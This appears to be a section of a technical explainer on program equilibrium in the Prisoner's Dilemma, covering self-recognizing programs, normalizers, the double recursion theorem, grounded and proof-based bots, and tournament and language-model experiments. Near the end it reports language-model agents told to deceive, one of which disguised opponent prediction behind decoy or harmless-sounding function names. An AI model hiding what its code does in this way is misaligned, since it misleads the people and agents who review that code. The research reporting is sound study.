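The players' programs no longer contain the normalizer, so two players cannot have different ones. If the organizer replaces `N` with a routine that also ignores variable names, every program switches to it at the same moment, and programs that accepted each other before still do. This works only if the programs don't specify a version of `N`. A line specifying version 2 would be part of a program's text, so that program would not recognize one that specifies version 1.

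An opponent could try program F's trick and define its own `N` to override the built-in one. But that definition would appear only in the opponent's text, so a sound `N` would give it a different standard form. The remaining danger is a mistake in the shared routine, which would expose every program that uses it. Such a mistake let one member of the group in the 2020 LessWrong tournament pass the group's common check with a different strategy.

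### Comparing only the subroutine that plays the game

The requirement that programs have identical text is hard to meet if they also do other work. Howard proposed comparing only the subroutine that each program uses to play the Prisoner's Dilemma. The programs could then differ everywhere else and still have what Howard called the same "gene" for this game. They could also keep records of earlier games, as long as the subroutine didn't use those records.

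Howard made the proposal to address the philosophical objection that two players with the same program are really one individual and so aren't playing a genuine game. Two programs that share only one subroutine are harder to regard as a single player.

The comparison is safe only if the rest of the program can't interfere with the subroutine, for example by defining a second `match`. A checker can't reliably detect such interference by reading the program. The rest of the code could override the subroutine only if some unrelated computation finishes, and no algorithm can predict whether every possible computation will finish.

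The rules of the game have to prevent it instead. Suppose each player submits two files, `pd.py` and `rest.py`. The runner starts `pd.py` alone in a fresh process, gives it the text of both players' `pd.py` files, and uses its output as that player's action. `rest.py` never runs during this game, so its contents cannot change the result.

Under these rules, the players are in an ordinary program game with `pd.py` as the program, so the equilibrium proof for exact copies applies unchanged. If players only promise to follow the two-file format, the proof doesn't apply, and an opponent can copy the subroutine and bypass it.

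The method works only if the players agree on the format and the subroutine, but the rest of their programs can differ.

### Two programs that name each other

Two players can also cooperate using programs that are deliberately different. Howard's P and Q, for example, cooperate with each other but not with their own copies. Howard does not print the programs, but calls them a model of symbiosis because the partners need not be related.

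P and Q cannot both store the other's full text, but each can compute it from a common template:

```
def play(opponent_text):
    which = {which}
    template = {hole}
    partner_text = template.format(which=3 - which, hole=repr(template))
    return "C" if opponent_text == partner_text else "D"
```

A build script fills in the template twice:

```
template = open("pair.template").read()
for which in (1, 2):
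    program = template.format(which=which, hole=repr(template))
    open(f"program_{which}.py", "w").write(program)
```

The two programs differ in one digit. P contains the line `which = 1` and Q contains `which = 2`. When P runs, `3 - which` is 2, so `partner_text` is the text of Q. When Q runs, `partner_text` is the text of P.

The pair (P, Q) is an equilibrium. Against P, a player gets 3 by submitting Q and at most 1 by submitting anything else, and the same is true with P and Q swapped. But the players must agree on who submits which program, because two copies of P defect against each other.

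In a large anonymous population where a share p of the players use P and the rest use Q, P's users average 3 − 2p and Q's users average 1 + 2p. The rarer program does better, so the population tends towards equal shares, where everyone averages 2. With self-recognizing programs, the more common one does better.

### The recursion theorem for two programs

The same method works for any two computable rules, even if each rule refers to both programs. Logicians call this result the double recursion theorem and credit it to Raymond Smullyan. Moss covers both this theorem and the single recursion theorem in *Recursion Theorems and Self-Replication Via Text Register Machine Programs*, using a language whose programs consist only of the symbols 1 and #. One exercise is to write "twin" programs, each of which writes out the other.

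**Double recursion theorem.** For any computable functions f and g, there are programs a and b such that a(x) = f(a, b, x) and b(x) = g(a, b, x) for every input x.

The proof needs only the single recursion theorem and the function s, which writes a fixed first input into a program. Define a function h with three inputs:

```
h(e, 1, x) = f(s(e, 1), s(e, 2), x)
h(e, 2, x) = g(s(e, 1), s(e, 2), x)
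```

This function is computable because f, g and s are. By the recursion theorem there is a program e with e(i, x) = h(e, i, x). (The theorem as stated earlier has one input besides e, but a program can receive i and x packed into a single text.) Now let a = s(e, 1) and b = s(e, 2). For every x:

```
a(x) = s(e, 1)(x)                  because a is s(e, 1)
     = e(1, x)                     by the s-m-n theorem
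     = h(e, 1, x)                  by the choice of e
     = f(s(e, 1), s(e, 2), x)      by the definition of h
     = f(a, b, x)                  because a is s(e, 1) and b is s(e, 2)
```

The same steps with 2 in place of 1 give b(x) = g(a, b, x), which completes the proof.

To get P and Q, let f return C exactly when x = b, and let g return C exactly when x = a. The programs a and b have different texts because s writes 1 into one and 2 into the other, so neither accepts itself.

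The theorem also covers programs in different languages. When s fixes the value of i, it can also translate e, so that a is in Python and b is in C++. Critch's two agents, which defected against each other because they were written in different languages, could have cooperated if their builders had generated them together. For a group of n programs, i runs from 1 to n.

### A pair with different normalizers

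Most builders will want programs that accept their own copies as well as their partner's. Let N1 and N2 be two sound normalizers. The double recursion theorem provides programs a and b with these rules:

```
a(x) = C if N1(x) = N1(a) or N1(x) = N1(b), and D otherwise
b(x) = C if N2(x) = N2(a) or N2(x) = N2(b), and D otherwise
```

Each program accepts both a and b, as substituting a or b for x shows.

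The pair (a, b) is an equilibrium. Suppose player 1 submits a and player 2 submits some program x. If a accepts x, then x behaves like a or like b, because N1 is sound. Both a and b accept a, so x does too, and player 2 gets 3. If a rejects x, player 2 gets at most 1. Since b gets 3 against a, it is a best reply to a. By the same argument with N2, a is a best reply to b. Two copies of a, or two copies of b, are also in equilibrium.

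The proof protects a and b but not edited copies of them. Let N1 ignore comments and spacing, and let N2 ignore variable names too. Let b′ be b with one variable renamed in the code and the template left as it was. Each row gives one program's actions:

| | a | b | b′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| **a** | C | C | D |
| **b** | C | C | C |
| **b′** | C | C | C |

N2 ignores the new name, so b accepts b′. Since b′ computes the same function as b, it cooperates with a. But N1 does not ignore the name, so a defects against b′, and the player who made this harmless-looking edit gets 0.

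The builders can fix this by making both programs accept any text x that either normalizer gives the same standard form as a or b. The two programs then have the same acceptance set and compute the same function. Every text they accept also computes that function, so all of these texts accept one another.

Each program must now contain both normalizers, and the builders must finish both designs before either can release a program. If version 1 is already public and accepts only exact copies, it cannot join such a pair. A later version can join only if the earlier one was built to compute the later one's text, or at least its standard form.

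### Conditions on behavior in a restricted language

All the methods so far depend on some agreed piece of code. A builder might prefer to accept any program with the right meaning, but no algorithm can always tell whether two programs in a general-purpose language mean the same thing. Van der Hoek and colleagues therefore use a language so small that an algorithm can check every condition written in it.

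A strategy in this language is a tree of actions with a condition on each branch. For the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, the tree has one branch that leads to C if its condition is true and another that leads to D otherwise. A condition can combine statements about either player's actions with "and", "or" and "not". In a game with several rounds, it can also refer to earlier or later rounds, for example "my opponent has never defected".

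The organizer looks for a coherent outcome, one in which each player's action satisfies that player's condition, instead of running the strategies separately. With two players and one round, there are only four outcomes to check.

The wording of a condition makes no difference here. Player 1 may write "player 2 cooperates" while player 2 writes "it is false that player 1 does not cooperate". A text comparison would find no match, but each condition is true in exactly the outcomes where the other player cooperates. A condition is either true or false in each of the four outcomes, so there are only 2⁴ = 16 different conditions, regardless of wording.

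If two players each cooperate exactly when the other does, there are still two coherent outcomes, mutual cooperation and mutual defection. Van der Hoek and colleagues prove that there is exactly one coherent outcome if no decision depends on itself, directly or through other decisions. Their theorem doesn't apply here, because each player's decision depends on itself through the other's.

The players therefore need a further rule, such as choosing the coherent outcome with the highest total payoff. They also need a default, such as mutual defection, for when no coherent outcome exists. Under these rules, no opponent can exploit a player who cooperates exactly when the opponent does. Their actions match in every coherent outcome, so the opponent gets either 3 for mutual cooperation or 1 for mutual defection.

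A player doesn't need to choose between outcomes if it cooperates exactly when the statement "if I cooperate, my opponent cooperates" is true. In logic, an "if" statement is true whenever its first part is false. Defecting would therefore make the statement true, which would require the player to cooperate, so defecting always contradicts the rule. Cooperating is consistent with the rule only if the opponent cooperates too.

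Van der Hoek and colleagues write that mutual defection stays coherent when both players use this condition, but under their own definition, mutual cooperation is the only coherent outcome. Against DefectBot, the condition has no coherent outcome, so the default rule applies and both players get 1.

The method requires much more computation in larger games. Checking a proposed outcome is quick, but deciding whether any coherent outcome exists is NP-complete, so no known algorithm handles every large case quickly. A game with thirty players and two actions each has more than a billion possible outcomes. Players also can't use ordinary code, because the language can express only conditions on actions.

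### Responding to the opponent's action

A builder who wants to keep a general-purpose language can drop recognition and make the program depend only on whether the opponent cooperates. The obvious way is to simulate the opponent and copy its action, but two programs that do this never finish. Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, adds a small chance, ε, of cooperating without a simulation:

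```
def grounded(opponent_text):
    if random() < EPSILON:
        return "C"
    return run(opponent_text, my_text)
```

When two of these programs meet, each usually runs the other, which usually runs the first again. Each program in this chain has a chance ε of stopping, so the chain continues past n programs with probability (1 − ε)ⁿ. This approaches zero as n grows, so the chain ends with probability 1, after 1/ε programs on average, or 20 if ε is 0.05. The last program returns C, the one that ran it returns C too, and so on back to the start, so both players cooperate.

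The program needs its own text only to pass it to the opponent. It doesn't compare that text with the opponent's, so added spaces and renamed variables make no difference, and the two players can use different values of ε.

The random chance does make the program slightly exploitable. Suppose the opponent cooperates with probability p. The grounded program then cooperates with probability q = ε + (1 − ε)p. With the payoffs used here, cooperating costs a player 1 point and gives the other player 3, so the opponent's average payoff is

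1 + 3q − p = 1 + 3ε + (2 − 3ε)p.

This rises with p as long as ε is below 2/3, so the best reply is to always cooperate, which earns 3. If ε is 0.05, DefectBot gets 1.15 on average and the grounded program gets 0.95, instead of 1 each.

Other programs try to prove something about the opponent instead of running it. Oesterheld showed in 2022 that three of these and the grounded program all cooperate with one another:

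| Program | When it cooperates |
|---|---|
| **DUPOC** | It finds a proof that the opponent cooperates with it. |
| **CIMCIC** | It finds a proof that, if it cooperates, the opponent does too. |
| **PrudentBot** | It finds a proof that the opponent cooperates with it, and another that the opponent defects against DefectBot with probability at least θ. |
| **ε-grounded** | The random chance ε occurs, or the simulated opponent cooperates. |

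Any two of the four form an equilibrium with mutual cooperation if 0 < ε ≤ 2/3 and θ ≤ 1 − ε. For example, when CIMCIC meets the grounded program, the grounded program either cooperates at once or copies CIMCIC, so it cooperates if CIMCIC does. CIMCIC can prove this from the code, and therefore cooperates.

The limit on θ is necessary because the grounded program defects against DefectBot only with probability 1 − ε. If PrudentBot requires a higher probability, it defects against the grounded program.

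The exact-copy program is not compatible with any of the other four programs. It defects against all of them because their texts differ from its own. The three proof-based programs defect in return, and the grounded program cooperates with it only with probability ε.

Oesterheld's result assumes proof searches with no length limit, which no real program can carry out. But *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* proves that DUPOC and CIMCIC still cooperate, with their own copies and with each other, if both search all proofs up to a large enough length. Barasz and colleagues, who introduced PrudentBot, added a note in 2021 that the bounded versions of their results had yet to be proved.

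The grounded program is easier to build, but it does not extend directly to three or more players. Cooper and colleagues point out that a program which simulates two opponents starts an average of 2 − 2ε further simulations. This average is more than one when ε is below 1/2, so the simulations can multiply without end. Cooper and colleagues solve this by giving all the programs a shared sequence of random numbers that limits how deep the simulations go.

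Every program in the table except PrudentBot also cooperates with CooperateBot, although defecting would score 4 instead of 3. The exact-copy program defects against CooperateBot and scores 4.

A builder can still use self-comparison to save time. Filan suggests a grounded program that first checks whether the opponent's text equals its own and, if so, cooperates without simulating it. A version with an extra space fails the check, but the program then simulates it and the two still cooperate.

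## Testing a self-comparing program, and the evidence from tournaments and experiments

A self-comparing program still runs without errors and returns C or D even if its self-text is out of date or its normalizer ignores too much. To find these faults, the builder has to play the program against opponents for which the right result is already known.

### Seven opponents, each in both directions

Seven opponents cover the faults described so far. For a quining program, the builder can make them as follows:

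1. An exact copy. The builder puts it in a different directory, in case the program depends on where its file is.
2. A copy with an added comment. The comment goes into the template, and the build script regenerates the program.
3. A renamed copy with its quotation regenerated. The builder renames one variable in the template and runs the script again.
4. A copy with a stale quotation. The builder renames the variable in the finished program and leaves the quoted template alone.
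5. The same policy with another normalizer, preferably one that somebody else wrote.
6. The earlier release, exactly as published.
7. An unconditional defector in the same format, for example a copy whose last line returns D whatever the comparison finds.

A program that receives its own text as an argument has no quotation, so it has no fourth opponent. The builder makes the second and third opponents by editing the program's file directly.

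Each pairing needs two runs:

```
for name, other_text in opponents:
    ours = play(program_text, other_text)
    theirs = play(other_text, program_text)
    print(name, ours, theirs)
```

Here `play(p, q)` starts p as the real game would, gives it the text q and returns its action. It should use the game's own runner if the organizer has published it, since an added header or a lost line break can stop a program from recognizing its copies. It should also report crashes separately from D, because some games count a crash as D, which can make a broken program look cautious.

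The table below is for a quining program that ignores comments and variable names and checks every quotation against the code around it. Bold marks the result its builder should expect.

| Opponent | Both cooperate | Both defect | Only one cooperates |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Exact copy** | **Expected** | The self-text is wrong, or the runner changes the texts. | The action depends on something besides the two texts, such as the file's location. |
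| **Added comment** | **Expected** | The normalizer keeps comments, perhaps only those in the quotation. | The program that cooperates has an unsound normalizer or a wrong self-text. |
| **Renamed, quotation regenerated** | **Expected** | The normalizer renames variables in the code but not in the quotation. | The program that cooperates has an unsound normalizer or a wrong self-text. |
| **Stale quotation** | The program does not check quotations. | The quotation comes from some other version. | **Expected**, if the stale copy is the one that cooperates. |
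| **Another normalizer** | The builders designed the two programs together, or both normalizers ignore too much. | **Expected** | The program that cooperates has an unsound normalizer or a wrong self-text. |
| **Earlier release** | The builder designed the releases to be compatible. | **Expected** otherwise | The release that cooperates has the other on a list, ignores too much or has a wrong self-text. |
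| **Defector in the same format** | The opponent is not an unconditional defector. | **Expected** | The normalizer ignores code that decides the action. |

For a program that requires exact equality, mutual defection is also the right result against the second and third opponents.

When only one program cooperates, the fault is in that program, and its result against its own copy narrows down the cause. If it rejects its own copy, its self-text is wrong. If it accepts its own copy, the earlier proof shows that its normalizer is unsound. (A list of old releases counts as part of the normalizer here.)

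The stale quine z fails against its own copy. Program L, which ignores the body of `N`, fails against program A. A release that lists its predecessor fails against the earlier release.

L would pass the seventh test if the defector differed only in its last line, because L compares last lines. But program F exploits L by changing the body of `N`. The builder therefore needs a separate defector for each thing the normalizer ignores, with the defection hidden there.

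### Graaskamp's first 56 moves

In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma tournament that Axelrod described in 1980, Graaskamp's entry changed its later play if the first 56 moves suggested that it was facing its twin. Every program also played a clone of itself, so the entry was certain to meet its twin. According to Howard, games in the first round of the competition lasted 200 moves, so the test took up 28% of a game.

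Comments, variable names and the choice of programming language don't affect a test based on moves, so two versions that differ only in these ways would pass each other's test. But an opponent could play the same 56 moves as the twin and then do something else, whereas an opponent with matching program text will also play as the twin would later.

It is hard to check today how well Graaskamp's test distinguished a twin from a merely similar program. *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament* (2025) got the surviving Fortran strategies from the second tournament running again, but Graaskamp's test appeared in the first tournament, from which only a report survives.

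### The 2013 tournament with visible source code

In 2013, LessWrong member AlexMennen ran the Scheme tournament mentioned earlier, which banned programs from reading files. Each entrant submitted one function, which received the opponent's source code and had ten seconds to return C or D. Each function played one round against every other entry. If a program crashed or ran out of time, its player got the payoff for cooperating, and the opponent got the payoff for facing a defector.

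Under two other rules, no program played against itself and entrants could not copy code from one another. With 21 entries, a program that cooperated only with exact copies of itself would therefore have defected in all 20 of its games.

The announcement of the *Prisoner's dilemma tournament results* names three programs at the top that ignored their opponents' code and acted at random. A reader then repeated the whole tournament 100 times to average out the luck, and the order changed:

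| Entry | How it played | Score in the tournament | Average of 100 repeats |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Quinn** | Cooperated only with the three entries that always cooperate | 33 | 37.08 |
| **selbram** | Defected every time | 34 | 36.15 |
| **Margaret Sy** | Defected at random, 80% of the time | 39 | 34.95 |
| **THE BLACK KNIGHT** | Cooperated or defected at random, 50% each | 36 | 32.48 |
| **rpglover64** | Cooperated or defected at random, 50% each | 38 | 32.03 |
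| **CooperateBot** | Always cooperated | 24 | 26.12 |
| **SlappedTogetherAtTheLastMinuteBot** | Cooperated with a defector, defected against itself | 20 | 24.24 |

*The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026) cites the three random programs as evidence that attempts to analyze opponents had failed thoroughly. In the repeats, however, the two programs with the best averages did examine their opponents, although both owed their scores mainly to defecting.

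selbram's result also gives a rough idea of how an exact-copy program would have done, since it too would have defected against everyone. It would probably have finished near the top without recognizing anybody. The comparison is only rough because some entries reacted to particular words in the code. The program in last place, for instance, searched for "quine", "eval" and "thread".

In the tournament, selbram's program always defected, which selbram had not intended. The program simulated its opponent and was supposed to copy the opponent's action, but only after checking that the opponent was a proper quine. selbram had expected it to meet many more programs that simulate their opponents, and to cooperate with them.

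Another entrant, HonoreDB, pointed out why such a check is hard to pass. A typical quine's first output works but differs from the original in some details, and only later copies are identical. An exact-copy program with this flaw would reject its own copies, and the first of the seven tests would reveal it.

BloodyShrimp's entry tried to exploit a similar weakness. It stored the length of its opponent's text and defected if the length later changed, to catch programs that put a slightly altered version of themselves into their simulations. The trick gained points, but mostly from programs that contained no quine and ran simple tests on their opponents.

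nshepperd's entry failed because of its surroundings. It crashed whenever it simulated a program that used Scheme's `eval` function in the ordinary way, because nshepperd's own version of `eval` expected an extra argument. Code typed into the interpreter also behaved differently from code in a file, which nshepperd had not expected. The entry scored 25 points. nshepperd suggested that a future organizer publish the code that runs the games, so that entrants could test with it.

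One entrant built in a form of self-recognition in case the program met a copy of itself. Afterwards, the entrant told anyone entering a later tournament with the same programs to put the token "LightninRoy" in their source code. A program that accepts every text containing a certain word has an extremely lenient normalizer. Any defector can include the word, especially once the entrant has published it.

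The participant who wrote the last-place program noticed before the deadline that it cooperated with DefectBot and defected against itself, thought this was "not a good sign", and left it unchanged. Another participant proposed that future tournaments also play each program against itself as a sanity check.

### The shared code of 2020

In the 2020 LessWrong tournament, a group of players agreed on shared code that their programs could recognize. *The Darwin Game* reports that a player called Measure stayed out of the group. Measure wanted to see the code before deciding whether to join, and asked how surprised the members would be if somebody got around the check for shared code and defected.

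A member then did so, using the line-break character described earlier. The test's seventh opponent is a defector in the shared format, but an ordinary one would not have exposed this flaw. The group would have needed a defector that used the same character, so somebody would have had to suspect that the check and Python split lines differently.

### Programs written independently by a language model

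Human entrants in 2013 wrote very different programs. In December 2025, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner reported an experiment on whether programs written by a language model could cooperate based on similarity without anyone coordinating them. They used DeepSeek-V3-0324, released in March 2025.

In each run, two agents based on this model each wrote a Python program separately, and the two programs then played 20 rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma. The programs could not call a language model during the game, so they had to examine the opponent's code with ordinary tools such as keyword searches and regular expressions. The prompt included suggestions to check whether the opponent's code seemed to mirror the program's own, count the words "DEFECT" and "COOPERATE", and be cautious about very long programs.

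Over 10 runs, the programs cooperated in 342 of 400 moves (85.5%). After a round in which both had cooperated, they cooperated again in 305 of 306 cases.

These two figures also show that only 37 of the other 94 moves (39%) were cooperative. Those 94 were either opening moves or followed a round without mutual cooperation. The totals would fit eight runs of unbroken cooperation and two in which cooperation largely failed.

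The experiment does not show that the programs recognized each other, because the game was repeated and a program could respond to its opponent's earlier moves. The prompt suggested Tit for Tat as a fallback if the analysis of the code was inconclusive. Tit for Tat cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's previous move. Two programs that ignored each other's code and played Tit for Tat would have cooperated in all 400 moves, compared with 85.5% in the experiment. Some of the code checks may therefore have prevented cooperation.

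The experiment also provides little evidence about self-reference, because each program receives its own text as an argument and never needs a quine. The agents wrote their programs separately, but they were the same model with the same instructions. Programs written by different models might have less in common.

An experimenter could separate recognition from reciprocity by having the same agents write programs for a single round, where there are no earlier moves to respond to. Adding defectors written in the same format would then show whether the similarity tests can be exploited.

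Another experiment in the same paper gives more reason to suspect that the programs relied heavily on the history of play. Agents based on Kimi-K2, another model from 2025, each wrote ten successive programs. After the first, they could read the opponent's previous program before writing the next. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner tracked how much each program used the opponent's code while running. This use was highest in the first version and then fell sharply. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the programs also became simpler, as the agents settled on variants of Tit for Tat.

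The agents still paid attention to each other, however. In the later versions, a language model judge rated only 9.9% of the strategies as unrelated to the opponent's previous one. The agents now did much of the reading themselves when writing their programs, rather than the programs doing it when they ran.

Some agents had instructions to deceive, and one of their plans shows how little a program can rely on names and keywords. In a coin-collecting game, the agent planned to predict its opponent's next move and hide the prediction behind a decoy function called `naive_greedy_move`, with comments describing a simple rule. The finished program left out the decoy but still predicted the opponent's move, using functions with harmless names such as `pick_target`.

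### A language model as the reader

A language model can also read the players' strategies during the game. In an August 2026 experiment, Glass replaced the programs with short strategies in ordinary English. One player, the dictator, either splits a sum of money equally with the other player or keeps all of it. The language model Claude Opus 4.6 read both players' strategies and decided what the dictator's strategy required. Each of nine strategies played both roles against every other strategy and against itself.

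One of them, Mirror, shares with another player if and only if that player would share with Mirror. This rule is circular, like two programs that each copy the other's action, but the model reached a decision every time. Mirror shared with a copy of itself and with seven of the other strategies, all of which shared with Mirror. It took everything from the strategy that always takes.

The other strategies matched less well. Of the 36 pairs of different strategies, both strategies shared in 19, neither shared in 8, and only one shared in 9. Most of these one-sided results follow from the strategies' rules. For example, one strategy is designed to punish players who are too generous.

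Glass argues that a language model can still recognize a reworded strategy, which a comparison of texts would miss, but that the model will sometimes misread a cooperative strategy. The nine strategies in this tournament follow different rules, so it doesn't measure how often the model would recognize a reworded copy.

One model reads for all the players, so it resembles a normalizer supplied by the organizer, and its mistakes can affect everyone. If the sum is 60, a player who misses a share because of a misreading loses about five times as much as a player gives up by sharing with someone.
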